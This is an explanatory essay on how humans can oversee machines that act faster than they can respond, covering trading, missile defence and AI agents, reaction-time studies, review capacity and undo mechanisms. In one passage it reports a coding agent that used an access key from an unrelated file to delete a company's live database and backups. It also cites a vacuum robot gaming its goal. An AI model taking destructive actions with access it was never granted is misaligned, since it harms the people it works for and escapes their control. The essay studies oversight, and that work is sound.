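# Human oversight of machines that act faster than people can respond

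## The problem of machines that act before people can respond

Human oversight of a machine means that people follow what the machine does and can correct or stop it. This is easy enough when the machine is slower than the people overseeing it, but many automated systems are faster. A trading program can send an order in far less than a second. An AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) can run dozens of commands while its user is still reading the first. The problem is what form human control can still take when the machine has finished before anyone has looked.

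In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. His argument does not depend on machines being smarter than people. Machines already worked much faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless. Even a working control can be used too late, as when a driver with good brakes reacts too slowly and hits a wall.

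Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because people need feedback to control it. He compared an overseer without timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves work but who cannot stand up because they receive no feedback about the position of their body. Slow processes can have the same problem. In one of his examples, a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, even though the owner could have shut the factory at any point in those months.

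Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People then have to exercise control before the machine starts, by stating its purpose correctly, which is difficult. Wiener illustrated the difficulty with "The Monkey's Paw" and similar tales, in which magic grants exactly what somebody asked for.

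The problem was on a research agenda by 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists research problems drafted with help from attendees of a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. One heading was control, which the paper summarizes as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought it might be desirable to keep some form of meaningful human control, especially over vehicles and weapons, and expected this to require technical work. They considered handoffs, when an automated car and its driver pass control between them, a promising area of study. They also wanted research on how to divide tasks between people and computers so that human judgment goes to "the highest-value decisions".

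That last request is based on the idea that human attention is scarce and has to be allocated. But it is still hard to tell which decisions are the valuable ones before a person has looked at them.

### The basic terms

Engineers call the job of the person in charge of an automated system "human supervisory control". Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which an operator interacts with a computer intermittently, getting feedback from a task and giving commands to it. The operator of a highly automated aircraft or missile battery does less by hand and spends more time on planning and decisions.

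A supervisor is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act until a person authorises the action, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by cause and effect, and their test amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is in the loop, nothing happens, so they call this person a gate. If the person is on the loop, the action goes ahead, so they call this person a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. The two arrangements can be only one level apart on a standard ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

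One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The car's emergency braking is too quick for anyone to correct as it happens, so a person can only adjust the thresholds beforehand.

Military writers use different words for similar arrangements. The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous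 category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one.

Neither position guarantees much by itself, since a person can approve everything without scrutiny. *Meaningful human control* therefore requires that people have the information, time, authority and means to determine what the machine does. The phrase gained ground in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing that Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for United Nations talks in 2016, identifies two premises behind it. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not supply that control. Philosophers and lawyers have since proposed more exact standards, but they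 disagree about them.

### Latency and volume

A machine can be too fast to oversee because of latency or volume, and people often treat these as the same problem. In a latency problem, a single action is over, or its harm has become unavoidable, before a person can react. In a volume problem, a person could review any one of the actions, but there are too many to review them all.

Emergency braking is purely a problem of latency. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, comes close to this in its automatic mode, which gives operators about 15 seconds to reject a launch. Cummings and colleagues judged that too short to sort out false radar targets or properly check whether an aircraft is friendly. To illustrate the problem of volume, they cite a simulation, reported by Cummings and Guerlain in 2004, in which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles. Performance and situational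 awareness dropped significantly when operators had 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos. The operators became saturated even though they were only supervising at a high level and not steering the missiles by hand.

The volume problem has a simple formula. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how institutions review AI output, proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

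where V is the number of items in a period, L is the review time that each needs and C is the reviewing time available. The number of actions that people can examine properly in the period, their *review capacity*, is therefore C divided by L.

Suppose one reviewer has 480 minutes a day and needs two minutes per action, which allows 240 reviews a day. Suppose also that 1% of actions are wrong and that the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones examined. If the machine takes 240 actions a day, there are 2.4 errors, of which the reviewer catches 2.16 and misses 0.24. If the machine takes 1,200 actions a day and the reviewer examines a random 240 of them, there are 12 errors. The reviewer still catches 2.16 but now misses 9.84, which is 41 times as many. Anyone who looks only at the errors caught will see no change. This is a problem because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, institutions adjust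 to the errors they observe.

The example optimistically assumes that the reviewer's attention never flags. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption and compares a filter that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and in the habit of clicking "approve", so a malicious action late in the queue gets through. Sending more actions for review can therefore produce a worse result. Because this finding comes from a model of fatigue rather than an experiment on people, it supports the direction of the effect better than any particular number.

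Latency and volume need different remedies. A second reviewer doubles the number of actions people can examine but doesn't help with emergency braking. A ten-second pause before an action takes effect may give a person time to respond, but it leaves a reviewer with 1,200 actions a day just as far behind. High volume can also cause latency, since an action that needs two minutes of attention may have to wait behind a hundred others.

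### Three settings

In automated trading, a program reads market prices and sends, changes or cancels orders on stock and futures exchanges without anyone approving each action. Staff choose the strategy, set how much the program may buy or sell, and watch the positions that build up. The usual harm is losses on trades that the firm never intended and cannot easily reverse. Harm can also spread to the rest of the market, as in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Latency and volume both prevent staff from checking each order, because orders execute before anyone can read them and there are far too many to read.

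A missile-defence system uses radar to find and classify objects in the air, and launches interceptors at those it classes as threats. The crew approves each launch or, in a faster mode, has a short time to veto it. The system may fire on a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, but the crew cannot simply take longer to think, because a real missile may arrive while they hold fire. The 2012 wording of the Pentagon's directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too quickly or bring too many targets at once. It did not let those weapons select people as targets.

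AI agents are the newest of these systems. They write and run code, edit files and send messages. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the European Union passed its AI Act before agents came into wide use. The user is supposed to approve the agent's steps, or at least to watch and interrupt. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval of every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and interrupting (on the loop). The figures do not show whether they interrupt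 at the right moments.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the founder's account. The agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It used an access key from an unrelated file to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway did not require confirmation. Rental customers lost bookings, though Railway later restored the data. Nine seconds is too short for an onlooker to step in, but the deletion did not need to happen that fast, and a confirmation step would have slowed it down. The crew of a missile battery cannot add a similar delay, because they have to respond before the incoming missile arrives.

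### Single actions or rules set in advance

People can oversee such machines at either of two levels. Under *action-level oversight*, a person reviews, approves or can veto each action. Under *policy-level oversight*, people set the rules, limits and stopping conditions in advance, and the machine acts within them without needing approval for each action.

The argument for overseeing individual actions is that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so no test before release can cover every sequence of actions. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's conduct while it runs. Russell and colleagues give a related reason to distrust rules. An engineer may be able to prove that a system meets its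 formal requirement, but cannot prove that the requirement captures what people wanted. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. A person watching would notice this at once. In the weapons debate, the campaign group Article 36 similarly calls for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", which a general approval of the weapon would not satisfy.

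*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. Mitchell and colleagues agree that agents produce steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, but they ask developers to redesign agents around the person in charge. The case for setting rules in advance is even stronger when a machine acts before a person can respond. For example, a driver who cannot correct an automatic emergency stop can still choose how sensitive the brakes should be. According to Baum and Laux, the overseer then has to judge whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, instead of whether a particular decision was acceptable. They think this kind of control may remain workable for AI agents even when the agents act too fast and at too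 large a scale for a person to react.

Most practical proposals combine human decisions with a policy set in advance. Bengio and colleagues recommend human decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Somebody has to define those points beforehand, so the human decisions also depend on the policy. This works only if people can describe the dangerous actions well enough in advance for the machine to stop before taking them, and if the person who receives the request for approval has the time and attention to refuse it.

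## Comparing the time available with the time a person needs

Before anyone puts a person in charge of stopping a machine, it makes sense to check whether that person would have enough time. The *time budget* runs from the first sign of a wrong action to the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any longer. The time that a person needs has five parts:

1. noticing that something has happened
2. understanding what it means
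3. deciding what to do
4. acting, for example by pressing a button
5. waiting for the stop to take effect

A person can intervene only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(stop) < B

where B is the time budget. The parts overlap a little in practice, as when a driver reaches for the wheel while still studying the road, so the plain sum is slightly cautious. It also matters when B begins. If a program displays its actions only after completing them, and they are irreversible, B is zero however attentive the person is.

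### How long people take

People can notice a simple signal and act on it very quickly. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the monitor and mouse. The researchers then subtracted the time each person needed to start a finger movement, measured in a tapping test, which left about 131 milliseconds for detecting the target.

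These people didn't have to understand or decide anything, because every target called for the same press. They had practised 20 times, and a new target came every second or two. The figure of 213 milliseconds is therefore close to a minimum for any human intervention. Even under these conditions, they failed to respond in time to about 3% of the targets.

Automated cars are a better guide to realistic cases, because the driver has to make sense of a situation. The driver may be reading or watching a film when the car reaches its limits and signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from the alarm, or from the critical event itself, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average takeover times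 in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, almost 13 times as long as the button press.

That range partly reflects how rushed people were. The average of nearly 20 seconds comes from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and could take their time. Earlier meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that each additional second of warning lengthens takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so a driver who gets one more second gains 0.7 to 0.8 seconds of slack.

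Response time also depends on what the driver was doing and how the alarm reached them. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies and found that holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and a purely visual alert added 1.41 seconds compared with a sound or vibration, although only a few studies tested either. Age had no consistent effect. If the same holds outside cars, a silent on-screen notification is a poor way to alert someone who is busy with something else.

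A driver taking over from an automated vehicle may move the wheel or pedal before understanding the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and noted that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between scenarios, but the time until they consciously steer or brake varies much more. This suggests that most of the variation comes from understanding and deciding. Researchers have often given drivers 7 seconds to take over, but in one early study drivers still understood the situation poorly with that much time.

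The studies in the review recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from these budgets and found that an average of 6.00 seconds remained after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The recommended budgets are therefore about three times as long as the takeover time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that takeover time alone is not enough to determine whether a takeover is safe. If the budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

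The last part of the sum, the delay before a stop takes effect, is easy to forget. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h is 233 metres, or 7 seconds, from a stationary obstacle. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 79 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.4 seconds at its original speed. The driver therefore has to start braking within 4.6 seconds. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds has 1.9 seconds to spare.

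### Price movements too short for anyone to stop

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) cites a trading system at the Singapore Exchange that responded to an order in less than 90 microseconds on average. It could respond more than 2,000 times in a row in the time a person takes to press a button once.

The best-known attempt to find the point at which trading becomes too fast for people to take part is "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time", which Neil Johnson and colleagues published in 2013. Its 2012 preprint, "Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology", describes a search through stock prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond on several exchanges. An event counted as extreme if the price moved at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in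 under 1.5 seconds. The search found 18,520 such events, or roughly 12 per trading day. Some lasted more than a second, but short ones were far more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

Johnson and colleagues then found that the sizes of events lasting longer than a second fitted a power law, a distribution with many small changes and a few very large ones. Price movements over longer periods typically follow this pattern. As the researchers included shorter and shorter events, the fit broke down, at about 950 milliseconds for upward spikes and 650 for crashes. They compared these thresholds with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate, and with the one second people need in many activities to notice something and react. They interpreted the results to mean that people and machines both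 influence prices over longer periods, but that only machines do so below the thresholds.

They also built a model to explain why prices would jump so often in a market of machines. In it, each of N traders chooses among a few strategies based on the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) strategies in all. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, and the typical price fluctuation grows roughly with √N. But very fast programs have to be simple and can use little past information, so m is small, there are few strategies, and many traders use the same one. They then buy or sell together, and the fluctuation grows roughly in proportion to N. Ten times as many traders would make fluctuations about three times as large in the first case and ten times as large in the second.

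The model fits the pattern, but the price data do not show who was trading, so they cannot confirm that crowding caused the events. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit and that choosing between them could require knowing who the traders were.

Golub and colleagues blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 events from four volatile months, using the same definition, and found that 67.85% began with *intermarket sweep orders*. A trader who sends such an order must also send orders to every other exchange to trade at its best displayed price, but US rules do not require the trader to take the next-best offers there. The rest of a large order can then use up one exchange's offers at worse and worse prices, even though better offers remain elsewhere. In October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds over 58 trades,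 the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, objected that many of the events do not require fast machines. They found 5,529 events in the large US companies of the S&P 500 index in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of these, a single order moved the best price by at least 0.5%, and a person could have placed that order. But their data recorded time only to the second, so they had to spread the trades evenly within each second.

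*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a follow-up with finer data, also gives evidence against machines reacting to each other as the cause. It covers 100 heavily traded stocks and counts 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The two figures are hard to compare because 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day during a short squeeze, when a rising price forces people who bet against a stock to buy it. In both years, the difference between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event. Henrichs and colleagues think traders cancel their offers, which leaves gaps between the remaining offers, and an ordinary order then makes the price jump across a gap.

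If these criticisms are right, Johnson and colleagues were probably wrong about the cause of many events, and their "all-machine" market is at best a partial explanation. The criticisms matter much less for oversight. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average. Since the fastest response takes 213 milliseconds, a person would have 200 milliseconds left to understand the price movement, decide what to do and get an order to the exchange, which is impossible even if a human trader started the event. The widening gap in prices might give some earlier warning, but Henrichs and colleagues measured it in quote changes instead of seconds, so it is unclear how much earlier.

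### Missiles and AI agents

Missile defence gives people more time, but detecting the launch and passing on the warning take up much of it. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides by the physicist Theodore Postol on the Patriot incidents of 2003, includes a timeline for warning bases about Iraqi missiles. In that timeline, an Al Hussein missile took about 6 to 7 minutes from launch to impact. Detecting the launch took about 20 seconds, analysing and broadcasting it 70, estimating the impact area 20, assessing the threat and issuing a warning 40, and sending a pager alert 30. These steps took 3 minutes in total, which left people at the base 3 to 4 minutes to respond. For a shorter-range missile that flew for 3 to 4 minutes, the corresponding steps took 2 minutes and 10 seconds and left only a minute or two.

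The Patriot crew's veto time of about 15 seconds is more than five times a driver's average takeover time. That is ample time to press a button, but Cummings and colleagues judged it too short to work out what the radar has found. A single "human reaction time" is therefore of little use in deciding whether people can oversee a machine, because the answer depends mostly on how long the particular judgement takes.

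The time available to stop an AI agent varies from one action to the next. An agent may spend minutes reading files and then do irreversible damage with one command. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, which is within the 5 to 15 seconds recommended for drivers. But a driver gets an alarm, knows what it means, and has a brake within reach. Someone watching a coding agent may have to spot a dangerous command in a stream of harmless ones, understand which system it affects, and find a way to cancel it after the agent has sent it to another company's server.

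Human oversight is harder when several agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems. The number of actions is as much a problem as the speed of each one.

### How many reviewers a stream of actions needs

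The condition V × L ≤ C also implies that a company needs at least λs reviewers if its machines take λ actions a minute and each review takes s minutes.

Suppose a company runs 50 AI agents, and each takes 6 consequential actions a minute, such as sending a message or changing a customer's record. If a review takes 20 seconds, one person can review 3 actions a minute, so the company needs 100 reviewers to check all 300, or two for every agent. Five reviewers could check 15 actions a minute, or 5% of the total. If one action in a thousand is wrong, the agents take 18 wrong actions an hour, and five reviewers who choose actions at random will see fewer than one of them on average.

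Even 100 reviewers are too few in practice. Actions arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot save idle time for busy moments, so the queue tends to grow indefinitely. If actions arrive at random and review times vary around 20 seconds, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 18 seconds with 101 reviewers and half a second with 110.

Small teams need proportionally more slack. A reviewer who works alone and receives 2.7 actions per minute is busy 90% of the time, about as much as each member of the team of 110, but the average action waits three minutes because no one else can take it.

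These numbers also assume that people review just as well when they have more to follow. Cummings and colleagues mention air traffic control studies with a result much like that of the Tomahawk simulation: performance declined significantly once people had to supervise more than 16 aircraft. A company that keeps adding agents may therefore find that s rises along with λ. (Loss of attention over a long session of approvals is a further problem.)

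More staff can solve the volume problem, if the company can afford them, by nearly eliminating the wait in the queue. But each review still takes 20 seconds, so if an action takes effect after 5 seconds, the review will finish too late however many reviewers there are. Extra people may even add delay if they have to pass information to each other, as in the missile warnings.

### How much harm can happen before a stop

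A person who is too slow to prevent the first wrong action may still prevent the thousandth. If a machine does harm at a rate of at most h, and D is the total delay until it stops, then

total harm ≤ h × D

The delay D starts at the first wrong action, so it includes any time before there was something for a person to notice. Suppose an agent sends 6 wrong invoices a minute. The staff notice after 4 minutes, take 2 minutes to understand the problem and decide what to do, and need another minute to shut the agent down. D is 7 minutes, and 42 customers get a wrong invoice. If all 50 agents have the same fault, 2,100 customers get one.

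The formula is also useful in reverse. A trading firm that can afford to lose $1 million and needs 5 minutes to stop a program must limit the program's losses to $200,000 a minute. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost a large amount of money while staff were still looking for the fault.

The bound holds only if h is the highest possible rate and the harm ends when the machine stops. It doesn't help when a single action does all the damage, as with the deleted database, because stopping the agent afterward prevents nothing. It can also be too low for markets, where other traders may keep reacting to a price after the faulty program has stopped.

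### What the averages hide

An average response time shorter than the budget does not mean that people will usually respond in time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used averages, that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are the outliers. Liang and colleagues also report that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses.

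In the braking example, the driver had to react within 4.6 seconds, and the average driver had 1.9 seconds to spare. Suppose drivers' reaction times have a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, which is within the range in the studies that Liang and colleagues list, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail. About 7% of drivers would then brake too late. A designer should therefore compare the time available with the slowest response the system must tolerate, perhaps that of the slowest person in a hundred or a thousand.

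People respond even more slowly when they are surprised. Zhang and colleagues found that people took control a second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Volunteers in a study of automated driving presumably expect to have to take control at some point. Someone who has watched a reliable system for months has less reason to expect to intervene, and may use the stop button for the first time in a real emergency.

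A person needs more time to understand an ambiguous situation, and may act on it quickly but wrongly. Postol's "informed guess" is that Patriot radars interfered with each other. When a pulse from one radar bounced off an aircraft and reached another radar slightly early or late, the second radar could register a false target, and at some altitudes and distances the target's apparent speed and descent matched those of a ballistic missile. Looking harder at the screen might not help a crew recognise such a target as false. Pilots had a similar problem. Cummings and colleagues describe an American F-16 pilot who got a warning of hostile radar and reacted fast enough to fire a missile in self-defence, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery.

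Finally, alarms often sound together because one fault can trigger many of them. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, hundreds went off within a very short period. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operators coped by concentrating on several wrong explanations and ignoring some of the information that contradicted them. Nothing on their panels indicated that a relief valve had stuck open, and no instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor core. Reacting faster would not have helped them work out which valve to close.

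## Slowing the machine or making its actions reversible

If a person needs more time than the time budget allows, a designer can extend it by delaying the action or keeping its effects reversible for a while afterward. Delay makes the machine less useful, and reversal requires somebody to save the old state and treat the new one as provisional. Both are harder to justify when a competitor or an enemy doesn't slow down.

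### Delays in trading

Some stock exchanges deliberately slow trading programs down, though not to help human supervisors. IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. According to IEX's *The Speed Bump*, the coil is 44 miles long. Price data from other exchanges bypasses the coil, so IEX can update its own prices before an incoming order executes.

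This matters for orders whose price automatically follows the best price on the market. Suppose an investor has such an order to buy 10,000 shares, currently at $10.00, and the price elsewhere falls to $9.99. Without the delay, a fast trader could reach IEX before it adjusts the order and sell the investor the shares for $100 too much. The delay lets IEX change the price while the trader's order is still in the fibre.

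In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, IEX compared the delay to a thousandth of the blink of an eye. A person who needs 213 milliseconds to press a button would need more than 600 such delays. US rules also discourage much longer delays. Traders generally may not ignore a better price on another exchange. Parker Poe (2016), a law firm, explains that SEC staff guidance extended this rule to prices on exchanges with a delay of less than one millisecond. An exchange that held every order for ten seconds could not rely on that guidance.

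Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a more thorough change, in which exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, so when news changes the value of a share, the first trader to react can trade at the old price before others withdraw their offers. Because even a tiny lead is enough, firms keep paying for faster equipment to beat their rivals. Budish and colleagues consider this spending a symptom of bad market design.

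To see why this would weaken the race, suppose one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another. In continuous trading, it wins whenever both react to the same news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, both firms usually get their orders in before the next auction and have to compete on price. The faster firm's lead matters only if the news comes so late that its order makes the auction and the other firm's does not, which happens once in a thousand times (0.1/100).

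In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching should leave more orders available to trade against, which would make mini flash crashes less likely. But a tenth of a second between auctions is less than half the time a person takes to press a button, so nobody could review an order before the auction. An auction every minute would give a person time to check one order, but not thousands, and investors would have to wait up to a minute to trade.

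Economists also disagree about whether fast trading needs fixing. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) notes that its defenders say it makes markets more efficient and shares easier to trade. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) found in a model that batch auctions do better than continuous trading if no investor has private information. Real markets usually include investors who do, so this result doesn't settle whether batch auctions would work better there.

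### Holding only the risky step

Pausing before every command would make an AI agent very slow, and most commands don't need a pause. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, worry that if each request for approval stops the whole agent, companies will oversee fewer actions. They suggest that the software running the agent should track which planned actions depend on each other. While a person considers a risky action, the software would suspend only the actions that need its result. Once the person has decided, the software would check those actions against current conditions before running them.

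Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records to a new database. It has copied everything and now needs approval to delete the old database. It also has to update a manual (8 minutes), test a search page (12 minutes) and, only after the deletion, cancel the old storage contract (5 minutes). The reviewer answers after 25 minutes.

| | Total time |
|---|---|
| No approval needed | 25 minutes |
| The whole agent waits | 50 minutes |
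| Only the deletion and the contract wait | 30 minutes |

The selective hold costs 5 minutes instead of 25, and the reviewer has just as long to think.

The final check matters because conditions can change in the meantime. If customers place 40 orders during those 25 minutes and the shop still saves them in the old database, the copy will lack them, and a deletion that was safe when the agent proposed it would destroy them. The software therefore has to recheck the deletion itself as well as the steps that follow it.

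A harder problem arises when the software misses a dependency. Suppose the agent also has to switch the shop to the new database. That step doesn't use the result of the deletion, so the software lets it run. The reviewer then refuses the deletion because 1,000 records are missing from the copy, but by then the shop has been using the incomplete copy for 20 minutes. Both steps depended on the copy being complete. The proposal comes from a legal analysis, not from trials, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

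The hold also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. A hold on the PocketOS agent's usual tools might not have caught its delete command, which it sent straight to the hosting company, Railway.

### Undoing an action

Railway already had an undo function that would have saved the PocketOS database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on Railway's blog, that customers who deleted stored data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the same command took effect immediately if a program sent it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a database this way, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent.

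A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now covered both routes. An agent can still send the command in an instant, but the owner now has two days to reverse it. However, a delayed deletion can look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer posting as meirelon saw the data still listed and kept repeating the command.

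Even a successful recovery can't restore the time a car-rental firm loses during an outage. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or program undoing the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. They use these conditions to sort the actions of AI agents into five classes:

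| Class | What people can recover | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing has changed | Act without asking |
| R1 | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Perhaps the earlier state, but only with outside help or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing, as when outsiders have read a message | Never act without authorisation |

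Actions are often hard to classify. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115 in R4. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a more serious class. Many of the differences arose from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change.

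Their experiments also showed that an undo command can destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a paragraph of a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all four test files. A program that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the program could not do this and left the file unchanged. Another test used Git, a system that programmers use to record versions of their code. A command that removes the latest version was meant to undo the agent's change, but it removed a colleague's later version instead, and the agent's change remained.

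For a task with many steps, a system can pair each action with one that compensates for it, then run the compensating actions in reverse order if the task has to be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces this method to database design. If an agent has reserved a car, charged the customer and sent a confirmation, the system sends a correction, refunds the money and cancels the reservation. But the customer has already read the first message and may have cancelled another booking because of it. If several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's steps may also require changes to the other agents' steps.

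*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running over long periods, found a way of rolling back actions in only 27 of 435 works, and a way of reversing effects on the outside world in even fewer. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that marks the steps it cannot reverse, because users might otherwise trust an undo button that only partly works.

Better undo functions might let people approve fewer actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of an agent doing 1,209 harmless tasks. Under their policy, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Saving a copy of private files before changing them would have reduced that to 1,903. Very few of the actions changed private files, so such backups might help more in other kinds of work.

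### Cancelling trades

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, can cancel a "clearly erroneous" stock trade made outside an exchange. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* defines such trades mostly by how far the price was from a reference price, usually that of the last sale. Outside normal trading hours, the threshold for a reference price of $40 is 10%, so FINRA would normally cancel a sale at $35.90 but not one at $36.10. An officer generally has to decide within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, or by the start of trading the next day in extraordinary circumstances.

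The best-known use of such rules followed the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, after the market closed that day, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but a sale at $17 stood, as did many other trades at very low prices.

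Using a price threshold let the exchanges cancel trades quickly, without first finding out what had caused the crash. The regulators' full findings came almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. But traders could not know on the day which trades would be cancelled. In June 2010, FINRA (2010) proposed a standard procedure for events involving 20 or more securities, and its threshold for such events is now 30%.

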